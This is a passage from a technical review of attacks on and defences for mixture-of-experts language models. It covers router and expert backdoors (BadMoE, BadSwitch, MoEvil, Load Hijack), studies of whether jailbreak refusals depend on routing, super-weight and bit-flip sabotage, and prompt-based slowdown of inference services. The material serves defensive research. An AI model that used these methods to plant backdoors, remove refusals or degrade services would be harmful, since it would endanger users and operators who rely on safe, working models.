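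BadMoE's success rate was at least 97% on every task except labelling the emotion in a tweet, where it averaged 62% in Mixtral, 76% in OLMoE and 93% in DeepSeekMoE. The emotion results in Mixtral and OLMoE had a standard deviation of nearly 20 points across repeated runs. When the model had to write text, the researchers counted an answer as a success if it contained a fixed insult or a stock refusal, so the results don't show that an attacker could make a model argue for an arbitrary position.

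### How idle the altered experts were

BadMoE alters experts that the model seldom uses on the target task. In OLMoE, the two altered experts handled 1.9% and 0.3% of ordinary tokens, compared with a layer average of 12.5%. In DeepSeekMoE, they handled 2.8% and 3.0%, against an average of 9.4%. Mixtral has few idle experts because it uses a quarter of them for each token. Its altered experts handled 19.6% and 22.4% of ordinary tokens, not far below the average of 25%, but the attack still worked.

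Wang and colleagues also tried altering experts with average or heavy use, and experts picked at random. Success ranged from 75% to 100%, and ordinary performance was about the same. Seldom-used experts gave the best result in three of four comparisons, so targeting them helped somewhat, but the attack didn't require it.

They then altered two OLMoE experts that were little used on the target task but were the two busiest on an unrelated one, summarising conversations, where they handled 72% and 55% of tokens. Because the trigger was absent, the altered experts did no visible harm there, and the summaries overlapped with human ones about as much as those of a model fine-tuned on clean data (35.1 against 34.9). The backdoor still worked on 499 of 500 triggered prompts. On 2,464 ordinary inputs, including code, long documents and text in 15 languages, it went off once in DeepSeekMoE and never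 in the other two models. Ordinary benchmarks would probably miss a backdoor like this wherever it was in the model.

BadPatches relies on frequently used routes instead of idle ones. Mixture-of-experts image models divide a picture into small squares, or patches, and some discard the patches that their routers score lowest. Te Lintelo and colleagues found that a trigger works better if it falls where the model is likely to process it. With one training image in 1,000 poisoned, accounting for this raised the success rate of a simple trigger in V-MoE from 64% to 93%.

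The paper's headline result, 83.2% success with one image in 10,000 poisoned, is much less typical. It comes from one of 12 combinations of model and trigger, and the model, pMoE, has just 36 million weights. At the same poisoning rate, the attack succeeded between 1% and 35% of the time in the other 11 combinations.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to routing. ViMoE discards no patches, yet success with the same simple trigger rose from 45% to 94%, so discarded patches can't be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that the borders between patches cut up an ordinary trigger. When te Lintelo and colleagues made V-MoE's patches much larger, success with ordinary trigger placement rose from 64% to 82%, closing more than half of the gap. Many dense image models also divide pictures into patches and might have the same weakness, but the experiments did not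 include one.

### Whether the router or the experts carry the backdoor

The best evidence on this comes from BadMoE, in which Wang and colleagues restored parts of the backdoored models and ran them again. On triggered inputs, the three backdoored models gave the attacker's output 196 to 199 times out of 200. When they replaced the two altered experts with the originals, this fell to 0 out of 200 in every model. Replacing two other experts had no effect. The changes to the attention weights stayed in place throughout, so they weren't enough on their own to produce the attacker's output.

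The researchers also forced the 200 ordinary inputs through the altered experts, and again none produced the attacker's output. The altered experts therefore have to receive hidden states that carry traces of the trigger, because routing alone does not set off the backdoor.

The paper's other measurements roughly indicate how much routing contributes. For each model, the table covers the altered expert that responded more strongly to the trigger. The figures are averages over all the tokens in a prompt, and the last column gives the typical size of the numbers in the expert's output.

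| Model | Tokens sent to the expert, without → with trigger | Size of its output when chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 19.6% → 22.8% | 0.66 → 1.31 |
| OLMoE | 1.9% → 7.8% | 0.12 → 0.60 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 3.0% → 7.6% | 0.30 → 4.57 |

In all three models, the expert's output grew by a larger factor than its share of tokens did. In DeepSeekMoE, the output grew by a factor of about 15 and the share of tokens by a factor of two and a half. The averages understate what happens at the trigger, since the router sent at least part of it to an altered expert in nearly every input. But the router already sent part of the trigger to the same experts in at least 98.8% of inputs before the researchers altered any weights.

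An even simpler comparison suggests that a backdoor doesn't need to control routing. Wang and colleagues built a conventional backdoor that altered all the experts instead of two and used a standard trigger chosen without regard to routing. It succeeded on 98.0% of triggered inputs in Mixtral and 100% in OLMoE, compared with 97.8% and 99.5% for BadMoE. A filter that deletes unlikely words from the input lowered the conventional backdoor's success by 60 points in both models, but BadMoE's by only 1 point in Mixtral and 18.5 in OLMoE. But BadMoE's triggers also read more naturally, and the experiment doesn't show whether its resistance to the filter came from that or from the triggers' effect on routing.

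A publisher who wants a model to produce a hidden insult or a wrong label can arrange this without targeting the router. This counts against the fifth premise, that the attacker has no easier way to do the same harm.

BadSwitch relies more heavily on routing, though not on the router's weights alone. It restricts triggered inputs to a selected group of experts and routes all other inputs normally. This requires the software running the model to recognise the trigger and impose the restriction, which ordinary software doesn't do. Wang and colleagues therefore retested BadSwitch with normal routing on three models and six tasks, and it succeeded on between 0% and 15.7% of triggered inputs.

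Zhao and colleagues report an ablation, in which one part of a method is removed to see what it contributed, and the result seems to contradict this. When they lifted the restriction in the Switch Transformer, the attack's success rate fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.9%. The two findings may be compatible, because a model that learns a backdoor under normal routing can use it there, but one that learns it under a restriction may fail when the restriction is removed.

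The ablation also shows that the best restriction raised the attack's success rate by only three points over no restriction. Confining triggered inputs to randomly selected groups of experts gave success rates of 53% and 42%, so a badly chosen restriction weakens the attack. Even the three-point gain may be noise, because the success rate of the same attack on the same task varied between 70% and 90% over ten rounds of training. The 90.4% in the main results is the highest of the ten.

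The effect on ordinary performance was just as uneven. Compared with models trained on clean data, the backdoored DeepSeekMoE was 23 points more accurate at labelling film reviews, while Qwen1.5-MoE was 41 points less accurate at answering questions at length. Differences this large make it hard to tell how much the backdoor itself harmed performance.

MoEvil is the clearest case where routing matters, even though the attacker never touches the router. Developers can build a mixture with little compute by using layers from several fine-tuned models as experts and training a new router to choose between them. Kim and colleagues found that earlier ways of making a model harmful had little effect on such a mixture when applied to only one expert, because the router often chose other experts, whose outputs diluted the harm. They altered their expert so that a router later trained by an honest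 developer would tend to choose it when the mixture answered a dangerous request.

With that one expert in place, the Llama-based mixture's harmfulness score rose from 0.58 to 79.42. Protecting the router's weights from tampering would not have prevented this, because those weights were exactly as the developer had trained them.

### What removed the backdoors

Defences can also help locate a backdoor, because some change the experts and others change only the routing. Wang and colleagues tried two defences designed for mixture-of-experts models. Deleting seldom-used experts in every layer stopped the attack completely in both Mixtral and OLMoE, but it also badly damaged the models, which evidently need even the experts they seldom use on one task. Mixtral's helpfulness score fell from 5.9 to 3.3 on a ten-point scale, and OLMoE almost lost its ability to summarise.

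Their other defence kept every expert in the model but stopped the router from choosing the least-used ones. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 18% in Mixtral and to 0.5% in OLMoE. This defence harmed ordinary performance less, though Mixtral's accuracy at classifying products still fell from 75% to 56%. So the backdoor is in the altered experts, but it depends on the router choosing them.

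Kim and colleagues reached a similar result for MoEvil. Safety training that adjusted only the router could make the mixture safe again, but the risk persisted, especially when the mixture contained several poisoned experts. They conclude that developers need to retrain the experts too, which takes more computation.

General-purpose defences worked less well. BadMoE's success rate in Mixtral stayed above 80% after removing weights, compression, further training on clean examples and several other defences. BadSwitch still succeeded 65% to 94% of the time in the Switch Transformer after input filtering or retraining on clean data.

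Te Lintelo and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor from V-MoE by pruning the parts of the network that are least active on clean images, on the assumption that a backdoor sits in those parts. The backdoor's success rate only went from 93% to between 91% and 93%, which is consistent with a backdoor that uses frequently active experts. A short period of retraining on clean images then lowered the rate to between 31% and 35%. The same treatment reduced a conventional backdoor's success rate to about 4%.

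### Altering the router alone

Load Hijack is the clearest test of what an altered router can do on its own, because Zhang and colleagues left the experts and attention weights unchanged. They aimed to overload one processor in a service that uses expert parallelism. After the trigger appears, the router sends nearly all later tokens to experts on the same processor, and the other processors have to wait for it.

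A router scores each token separately, so it can react to an earlier trigger only if attention has carried information about that trigger into the token's hidden state. This makes it difficult to change the routing only when the trigger is present. The researchers' first attempts sent every token to the chosen experts whether or not the trigger was there. When the trigger was present, their final version sent 92.3% to 95.6% of token assignments to the chosen experts, across three models and four collections of text. Without the trigger, those experts' share stayed within 1.1 percentage points of normal, which is 24.5% in Mixtral, 11.4% in OLMoE and 6.3% in Qwen1.5-MoE.

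This strongly supports the first premise, at least for control over computation. An attacker who changes a tiny fraction of the weights can decide where almost all the routed work goes, and can turn this control on and off with a few words of input.

The same experiment suggests that control over the model's answers is much weaker. With the trigger present, about 94% of Mixtral's assignments went to the same two experts in each layer, yet its scores on two multiple-choice tests were within 0.2 points of the original model's. OLMoE lost less than 2 points. Qwen1.5-MoE lost about 7.5 points on each test, even though it has four shared experts per layer.

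These losses are small compared with the damage from choosing experts at random in the earlier experiment. They show that a model can still answer correctly when tokens go to the wrong experts. But Zhang and colleagues took care to keep the model useful, so their results don't show how much damage a router change could do at worst.

The slowdown was also modest compared with the change in routing. The researchers ran Mixtral on four graphics processors, each holding two experts per layer. The slowest 1% of requests waited at least 1.43 times as long for the first token as they did under ordinary traffic, and throughput fell to 0.86 times its normal level. The overloaded processor did 94.5% of the expert work, nearly four times its usual share of about 25%. If expert calculations had taken up all the running time, throughput would have fallen to about 0.26 times its normal level. Most of the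 time presumably went on work the altered router didn't affect, such as attention and communication.

The study's only test on a running service compared ordinary traffic with triggered traffic. An attacker whose requests made up a small part of the traffic would probably cause a smaller slowdown and would have to keep sending them.

The attack also assumes that the publisher knows which processor will hold which experts, and that this arrangement stays fixed. That may be realistic for someone running a popular model with default settings, but it is less so for a large service that regularly changes which experts it duplicates, as DeepSeek's does.

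Concealment was only partly successful. Although ordinary routing looked almost normal, Mixtral's perplexity on ordinary web text rose 34%, from 9.1 to 12.2, even without the trigger. Qwen1.5-MoE's rose 19%, and it lost nearly 4 points on both multiple-choice tests. Anyone who compared the altered checkpoint with the original would notice differences of this size. The change was much better hidden in OLMoE, whose perplexity rose 3%. During an attack, an operator who monitored the load on each processor would see the overload, unless triggered requests were rare.

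The router is a natural target for an attacker who wants to slow a service down, because it decides how the work is divided. The hostile prompts mentioned earlier can also slow a service, and they need no access to the weights. A poisoned router allows a more selective attack, because the attacker can keep the trigger private and choose which processor to target, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether it slows a service more than hostile prompts do.

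## Does a model's safety training depend on its router?

Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. If the router decides whether such a request reaches the experts that produce a refusal, someone could remove the refusals by altering the router and leave the model otherwise intact. That would strongly support the premise that the router concentrates control over the model's behaviour.

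The routing hypothesis is that a model's refusal depends on the router sending a harmful request to particular experts. *SAFEx* (2025) calls this dependence "positional vulnerability". The distributed hypothesis is that the model's experts, attention weights and shared experts produce the refusal together, whatever route the request takes.

Harmful and harmless requests usually differ in topic too, so a difference in their routes doesn't show which hypothesis is right. A better test holds the routes fixed. Suppose extra safety training makes a model refuse more jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past its refusals. Researchers can record which experts the model used before that training, then make the trained model use the same ones. The improvement should disappear if the routing hypothesis is right, but remain if the distributed hypothesis is right, because the retrained weights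 are still there.

The opposite test changes the routes and leaves the experts unchanged. If a jailbreak works because the prompt takes the wrong route, sending it along the route of a refused request should restore the refusal. Under the distributed hypothesis, rerouting should make little difference.

### Whether harmful requests have their own routes

In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) recorded Mixtral's routes for 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts. The 174 most-used of the model's 256 experts accounted for 80% of the routing on harmful prompts, compared with 176 on harmless ones. If all experts were used equally, it would take 205 to reach 80%, so use was broad but somewhat uneven, and the spread was almost the same for both groups. Siddiky classed 216 experts as shared between the groups. With so few prompts, chance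 or topic could explain why some of the other 40 were not.

Siddiky also switched off five experts, and refusals on 100 harmful prompts fell from 24 to 14. In a second run, with a different five switched off, they fell from 34 to 22. The unaltered model's count differed by 10 between the two runs, about as much as the effect, and Siddiky did not compare these experts with randomly chosen ones. This is weak evidence that those experts matter for refusals.

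*MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that general requests to DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B used a wide range of experts, while safety-related ones used a narrow set. Both findings could be right, because Mixtral has few idle experts. But a collection of harmful requests also covers fewer topics than a general one, which could by itself narrow the range of experts used.

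The best evidence for the routing hypothesis comes from Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*. They fine-tuned OLMoE on an ordinary task with some harmful examples mixed in, and its share of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 0% to 62%. As training went on, the routes for harmful requests drifted further from the original ones, and the model became more harmful. Their defence, SafeMoE, penalises the drift

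D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the original router gave to expert *i* for a harmful request, and qᵢ is the probability after fine-tuning. With this penalty, only 5% of OLMoE's answers were unsafe, and training took about 2% longer. In five larger models, the unsafe share fell from between 67% and 84% to between 2% and 8%.

These effects are large, but they don't isolate the router's role. The router's scores depend on the hidden state as well as on its own weights, so a penalty on changed scores also discourages changes to the hidden state. If the rest of the model uses the hidden state to recognize harmful requests, SafeMoE could preserve refusals even if they didn't depend on routing.

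### Repairing experts under fixed routing

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) held the routes fixed. They suspected that ordinary safety fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, can take what they call an alignment shortcut, in which the model learns to refuse a jailbreak by sending it to experts that already refuse. The experts that used to answer it stay unchanged, and a new jailbreak may reach them again.

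Their method, RASA, works on the experts and the router in turn:

1. It pairs plain harmful requests that the model refuses with jailbreak versions of the same requests that succeed.
2. It identifies the experts that the model uses more for the successful jailbreaks than for the refused requests.
3. It freezes the router and trains only those experts to refuse.
4. It freezes all the experts and trains the router so that, on average, jailbreaks take the same routes as the refused requests.

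It then repeats the cycle. Freezing the router in the third step closes the shortcut, because the only way left to reduce the training error is to change the experts themselves. (Liang and colleagues call these "Safety-Critical Experts". Kim, Song and colleagues use the same name for almost the opposite thing, the experts that make an unaltered model refuse.)

The test for the shortcut forced OLMoE to use its original routes while it read each jailbreak, then let it write its answer normally. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that got a harmless answer.

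| Jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning, new routes → original routes | RASA, new routes → original routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% → 61% | 100% → 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% → 54% | 100% → 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% → 55% | 100% → 96% |

Restoring the old routes removed 51% to 73% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, but only 4% to 11% of the improvement from RASA. Full fine-tuning had therefore changed both the routes and the experts, and neither hypothesis explains its whole effect. Mixtral showed a similar drop of about 40 points.

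This contrast is partly a result of RASA's design. Its fourth step keeps routing close to the original, so restoring the original routes changes little, whereas full fine-tuning shifted routing five to nine times as much. The fully fine-tuned models were also unusually cautious. They refused between 50% and 100% of the prompts in XsTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, while the original OLMoE refused 17% and the original Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 5%. Developers are unlikely to release models that refuse this often, so the experiment shows that the shortcut can happen, but not that it is common in commercial safety training.

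#### Tests of necessity and sufficiency

Liang and colleagues then put the original versions of the repaired experts back into the repaired OLMoE. The share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%, even though RASA's retrained router was still in place. Restoring an equal number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92%. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because RASA had never altered most of the random experts, so restoring them changed nothing.

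The sufficiency test is more informative. Copying only the repaired experts into the original model, while keeping that model's router, raised the share of harmless answers from 10% to 74%, about 70% of the possible improvement.

The repaired set may be larger than the 10% to 15% of experts in each layer that the main text reports. An appendix puts it at 234 to 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts (about a quarter), all in a few layers.

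Liang and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the routes change and the experts don't, by leaving out half of the method and training only the router. OLMoE then gave harmless answers to 18% of FlipAttack prompts and 8% of DeepInception prompts, no better than before any training. When they trained only the experts, the figures were 100% and 90%. Sending jailbreaks along the routes of refused requests therefore did not bring the refusals back, which is evidence against the routing hypothesis. But the method matched average routes over many prompts, so a closer match for individual tokens might have worked better.

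Retraining randomly chosen experts stopped the jailbreak used in training about as well as retraining the selected ones, but refusals of harmless questions rose by 22 to 72 percentage points. Liang and colleagues interpret this as another case of the shortcut, but they don't report repeating the fixed-route test on these models. The result could equally mean that almost any group of experts can learn to refuse, as the distributed hypothesis would suggest. Choosing the right experts would then matter mainly for avoiding needless refusals.

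#### How well the repair works

After training on all three jailbreaks, OLMoE gave harmless answers to 98% to 100% of the jailbreak prompts and Qwen3-30B-A3B to 100%, compared with 4% to 9% for the original Qwen model. On harmful requests from a different collection, OLMoE gave harmless answers 87% to 99% of the time. General abilities stayed about the same, but the models refused more harmless questions. Those refusals rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen.

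Training on one kind of jailbreak often gave little protection against the others. After training on Persuasion alone, Qwen gave no harmless answers to FlipAttack. An automated multi-turn attack succeeded about half the time, even against a version of RASA adapted to it.

Liang and colleagues also built an attack that tries to steer prompts around the repaired experts. It succeeded 85% of the time against the original OLMoE, 60% against the fully fine-tuned version and 12% against RASA. This result partly addresses the doubt about the fixed-route test, because here the attacker was trying to change the routes, but it covers only one type of attack on one small model.

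### Safety training in shared experts

If refusals need not depend on the route, developers could strengthen them in a part of the model that every token uses. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEAL* by adding small sets of trainable weights to the shared experts, amounting to 0.06% to 0.25% of the model, and freezing everything else. They trained these weights on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, making the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one.

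The tests covered plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, and an attack that disabled neurons in the routed experts. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model complied with before and after SEAL.

| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | Plain requests, routed neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 28% → 16% | 66% → 58% | 87% → 74% | 39% → 15% |
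| DeepSeekMoE | 61% → 9% | 70% → 47% | 94% → 87% | 74% → 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21% → 2% | 54% → 34% | 78% → 49% | 48% → 26% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6% → 1% | 32% → 24% | 53% → 47% | 6% → 13% |

The last column is the most relevant to routing. In three of the four models, stronger shared experts made up for much of the damage to the routed ones, but in Qwen3.5 they made matters worse. Qwen3.5's shared expert is only 512 neurons wide, about a tenth the width of Qwen1.5-MoE's, and Meng and colleagues suggest that most of the model's safety depends on routed experts. They also suggest that training the shared expert may have disturbed the routing those experts relied on.

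In Qwen1.5-MoE, the effect of safety training depended on which experts were trained. Training a similar number of weights in three routed experts lowered compliance with plain requests only from 27.5% to 22.2%. A variant of SEAL that avoids overwriting neurons already involved in safety lowered it to 13.1%. When the attacker disabled neurons in both shared and routed experts, compliance was 4.8% if both had been trained and 16.6% if only the shared experts had. The paper's abstract attributes the 4.8% to combining SEAL with a router-level defence, but the experiment trained routed experts, not the router.

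*SEAL* supports the distributed hypothesis, at least for models with large shared experts, because the new training takes effect without the router having to select the experts that received it. This support is indirect because a shared expert changes the hidden state that later routers receive, so SEAL may also change routes. Meng and colleagues did not hold routing fixed or test an attack on the router alone.

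### Why refusals can fail with or without a change of route

Two red-teaming studies, which attack models to find their weaknesses, seem to contradict each other. *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that disturbing the routers in a few layers weakens refusals. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that routing depends mostly on a request's topic, and that safety can fail while routing stays almost unchanged.

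A refusal can depend on both the router and the experts it selects. Suppose a model refuses whenever a refusal score exceeds 1, and attention and shared experts contribute 0.5 to that score. The router selects two experts that suit the topic and weights them equally, and each has a refusal strength of 0.8. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.3, so the model refuses. If the router selected two other experts with a strength of 0.2, the total would be 0.7 and the model would comply. It would also comply if the router selected the original two experts but their strength had fallen to 0.2.

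Real models don't add up a single score like this, but the example shows that changing the route can break a refusal even if the router plays no part in recognising harm. The router may only be sending a chemistry question to experts that handle chemistry and have also learned when to refuse. SEAL is meant to have an effect like raising the shared contribution from 0.5 to 0.9, which would bring the total to 1.1 in both bad cases, so the model would still refuse.

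How much a route controls also depends on the behaviour. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B to use chosen experts, for harmless purposes. Forcing the experts typically used for the colon in clock times raised the share of digits in the model's output from 9% to 79%, while forcing random experts gave 2%. Forcing the experts typically used for religious words made such words about seven times as likely as forcing random experts did, but the words remained rare and the text hardly changed.

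Part of this effect came from how heavily the model weighted the forced experts. In the religion test, the effect disappeared when the forced expert had only an equal share of the mixing weight. The religion effect was about threefold in Qwen1.5-MoE but absent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The study did not test refusals, but its results are a reason not to assume that a router controls every behaviour equally, or that a result from one model applies to another.

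For refusals, the first premise therefore holds only in a weak form. Changing the routes can stop a model from refusing, so the router has control over its safety. But changing the experts can also stop refusals, even with the router intact. The backdoors described earlier were similar, since they lay in altered experts that the router still had to select.

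## Other critical weights, and attacks that leave the router untouched

The fifth premise is that an attacker has no easier way to do the same harm than altering the router. An attacker who wants to remove a model's refusals can retrain the experts instead. Attackers who want to ruin a model or slow it down have other options, some of which need far fewer changes than any published router attack, or none at all.

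### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero, and the model began to write gibberish. Its average score on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, about what guessing would give, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When they kept that weight and instead zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the first, the average score fell by less than one point.

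They call such a weight a super weight. None of the models they examined has a router. Most have one to three super weights, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six.

A super weight amplifies one signal so strongly that a single entry of the hidden state becomes enormous. The residual path then carries this value through all the later layers, whatever the prompt. When Yu and colleagues restored the value but left the weight at zero, the average score recovered to only about 50%, so the weight must also matter in other ways. Without the weight, models gave more probability to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's most likely continuation was "the", at 9%.

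*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, July 2026) confirmed the effect in all five models where the researchers zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73% to 61%, because a model that can no longer write may still pick the most likely of four answers. Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B also collapsed.

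In five other models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, they zeroed the two largest weights of the relevant kind, and almost nothing changed. They took this as evidence that not all models depend on super weights. But the original study had found that most very large weights are harmless to remove, so the test may have missed the critical ones. One of the five models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, found 52 bits in that model that could each ruin it if flipped. Flipping a bit is not the same as zeroing a weight, but the model clearly depends on some single weights.

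### Super experts

Mixture-of-experts models have something similar on a larger scale. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a few experts, which they call super experts, occasionally produce extreme outputs that create the same kind of enormous entry in the hidden state. Mixtral has one among its 256 experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B has three among 6,144, DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two and DeepSeek-R1 has ten. The table shows average test scores after removing these experts and after removing the same number of random experts instead.

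| Model | Original | Super experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

DeepSeek-R1's row is not directly comparable with the others because it comes from harder tests of mathematics, science and programming that require long answers. The model's perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, even though it could no longer solve any problems from two mathematics competitions. An operator who monitored only perplexity could badly underestimate the damage.

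Removing the super experts disrupts attention. A typical attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over the tokens in the text. When no token is relevant, it puts most of that total on a few tokens with little content, usually the first ones. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks, and the enormous entries mark them as such. Without the super experts, the sinks disappear and attention goes to the wrong tokens.

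A model should therefore suffer less if it has another way to handle spare attention. GPT-OSS-20B does, because each of its heads can attend to no token at all. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) removed the super experts from both kinds of model, then had the models label online comments. Qwen3-30B-A3B no longer gave any readable answers, while GPT-OSS-20B's score rose from 0.63 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

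Super experts also weaken the best reason for calling a router a hub, which was that traffic measures importance. Qwen's router sends each super expert anywhere from a tenth of an equal share of tokens to slightly more than an equal share. When Aleksandrov and colleagues deleted the least-used half of the experts in two adapted versions of Qwen, neither model gave a readable answer. When they deleted the same number of experts but kept the super experts, the models scored 0.80 and 0.77, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 for the intact versions.

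The two targets are close in size. By the formula given earlier, Qwen's three super experts hold about 14.2 million weights, and all its routers together hold 12.6 million. However, Su and colleagues got their results by removing whole experts, and an attacker may not need to change nearly that many weights.

### Bit flips outside the router

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped the sign bits of two weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one in each of two experts. The model's accuracy on 50 mathematics questions fell from 78% to 0%. After 27 random sign flips, it still solved 70% of them. Both experts are among the three super experts that Su and colleagues identified.

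Models without routers can be just as fragile. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites a study in which three flips ruined an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B. The table also includes results from Guo and colleagues, who used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and from Galil and colleagues, who used the mathematics questions also used for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Study | Model without a router | Chosen flips | Accuracy |
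|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, in bfloat16 | 1 | 53–77% → 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | The same seven, with 8-bit weights | 1 (5 in Gemma3-12B) | 48–79% → 0–8% |
| Galil and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 4 | 86% → 4% |
| Galil and colleagues | Nemotron Nano 8B | 17 | 94% → 0% |

Random flips do far less damage here too. Liu and Chen flipped roughly 200,000 bits at once in OPT-125M, a small model, or 3 in every 10,000 bits of the weights they studied. Perplexity exceeded 100 in only 26 of 500 trials, though in the failures they examined most closely, flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the collapse.

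These results count against the second premise, at least for worst-case loss of accuracy. Galil and colleagues also reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to 0% by flipping only the highest exponent bit of one weight, and in a case they traced, the damage was in an expert. A flip in the router could not lower accuracy any further.

A Rowhammer attack is much more likely to be possible if it needs only one bit flip. In the bfloat16 versions of their seven models, Guo and colleagues found between 8 and 53 bits that could each push MMLU accuracy below random guessing. If one bit in 75,000 can flip, as on the A6000 with error correction off, the chance that at least one of 53 suitable bits can flip is about 1 in 1,400. The chance is far lower for the Groundhog attack by Lin and colleagues, which needs several specific bits at once. However, these studies assume that the attacker can change any bit,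 so they have the same gap between simulation and hardware as the work on routers.

Attacks on the router may still be easier to conceal. A model that scores 0% is obviously broken. Guo and colleagues call their flips sneaky because each changed weight stays within the normal range for its layer, which would get past a check for extreme values but not a check of the answers. In Mixtral, by contrast, router flips made the answers many times longer while accuracy stayed close to normal. Galil and colleagues' two flips also made Qwen repeat itself, but the answers were useless, and the researchers did not measure how long the repetition went on.

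Still, an attack can do damage that is hard to notice without targeting a router. *TFL* (2026) describes an earlier attack, SilentStriker, in which bit flips make a language model give wrong answers in fluent, natural text. Nobody has compared router attacks with attacks like SilentStriker in the same model, using the same number of flips and the same detection tests.

### Slowing a service with prompts

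*RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) showed that an ordinary customer can overload a few experts with hostile prompts, without changing any weights. If most of a prompt's tokens have nearly the same hidden state, an unaltered router sends nearly all of them to the same experts, and the other processors have to wait for the ones hosting those experts.

The arrangement of the experts limits how bad this can get. If each token uses *k* experts and there are *M* processors with *m* experts each, the busiest processor can have at most

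R = min(*k*, *m*) / (*k*/*M*)

times its fair share of the expert work. Mixtral uses two experts per token, so on eight processors with one expert each, R = 1/(2/8) = 4. The attacker usually achieves less, because overloaded experts may be on different processors and the prompts don't control which experts they overload.

Huang and colleagues measured how long a model takes to produce its first token, relative to the time it takes under ordinary traffic. In each cell, the first figure is for batches in which half the requests were hostile, and the second is for batches in which all were.

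| Model | 2 processors | 4 processors | 8 processors | 32 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.07, 1.23 | 1.31, 1.75 | 1.61, 2.48 | not applicable |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.07, 1.14 | 1.10, 1.19 | 1.12, 1.22 | 1.53, 2.15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.03, 1.07 | 1.06, 1.17 | 1.08, 1.20 | not tested |

The delay grows as operators spread a model over more processors for efficiency. In tests on eight processors, between 1.4% and 13.6% of requests, depending on the model, missed a deadline that 99% normally meet. Placing the most easily overloaded experts on separate processors helped in some arrangements. For example, it lowered the paper's measure of imbalance by about 37% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 processors. It did not help when a model used very few experts per token or ran on a large number of processors.

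The paper also reports a 3.06-fold delay for Mixtral in a separate test on a commercial service. Huang and colleagues sent 100 hostile and 100 normal prompts of 20,000 tokens each. The first token took an average of 25.8 seconds for the hostile prompts and 5.3 seconds for the normal ones, a ratio of 4.9. The 3.06 figure is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

Expert overload probably doesn't explain the whole delay on that service. The average ratio of 4.9 is above Mixtral's ceiling of 4, and the ceiling applies only to the expert work, which is part of the wait. GPT-OSS-20B's lower bound was 2.4 on a commercial service, compared with a delay of 1.2 in the controlled test. Other customers' traffic, queues or differences in how the service handled the two sets of prompts may have contributed. Outsiders can't see how such a service arranges its processors.

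That also makes 3.06 a poor number to compare with results from altered weights. In the Load Hijack study, a poisoned router on four processors made the slowest 1% of requests wait at least 1.43 times as long for their first token. The controlled prompt test, also on four processors, gave 1.75, but for whole batches, on different hardware and with different ordinary traffic as the baseline. The Groundhog attack lengthens answers, whereas the test on commercial services limited every answer to one token. A fair comparison would use one model on one set of processors, with the same placement of experts and the same share of hostile requests.

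Even so, the fifth premise looks weak for an attacker who only wants to slow a service, because prompts caused delays roughly as long as those from a poisoned router. But the attacker has to keep paying for the prompts, and the operator can see them and block the account that sends them.

### When the attacker can rewrite everything

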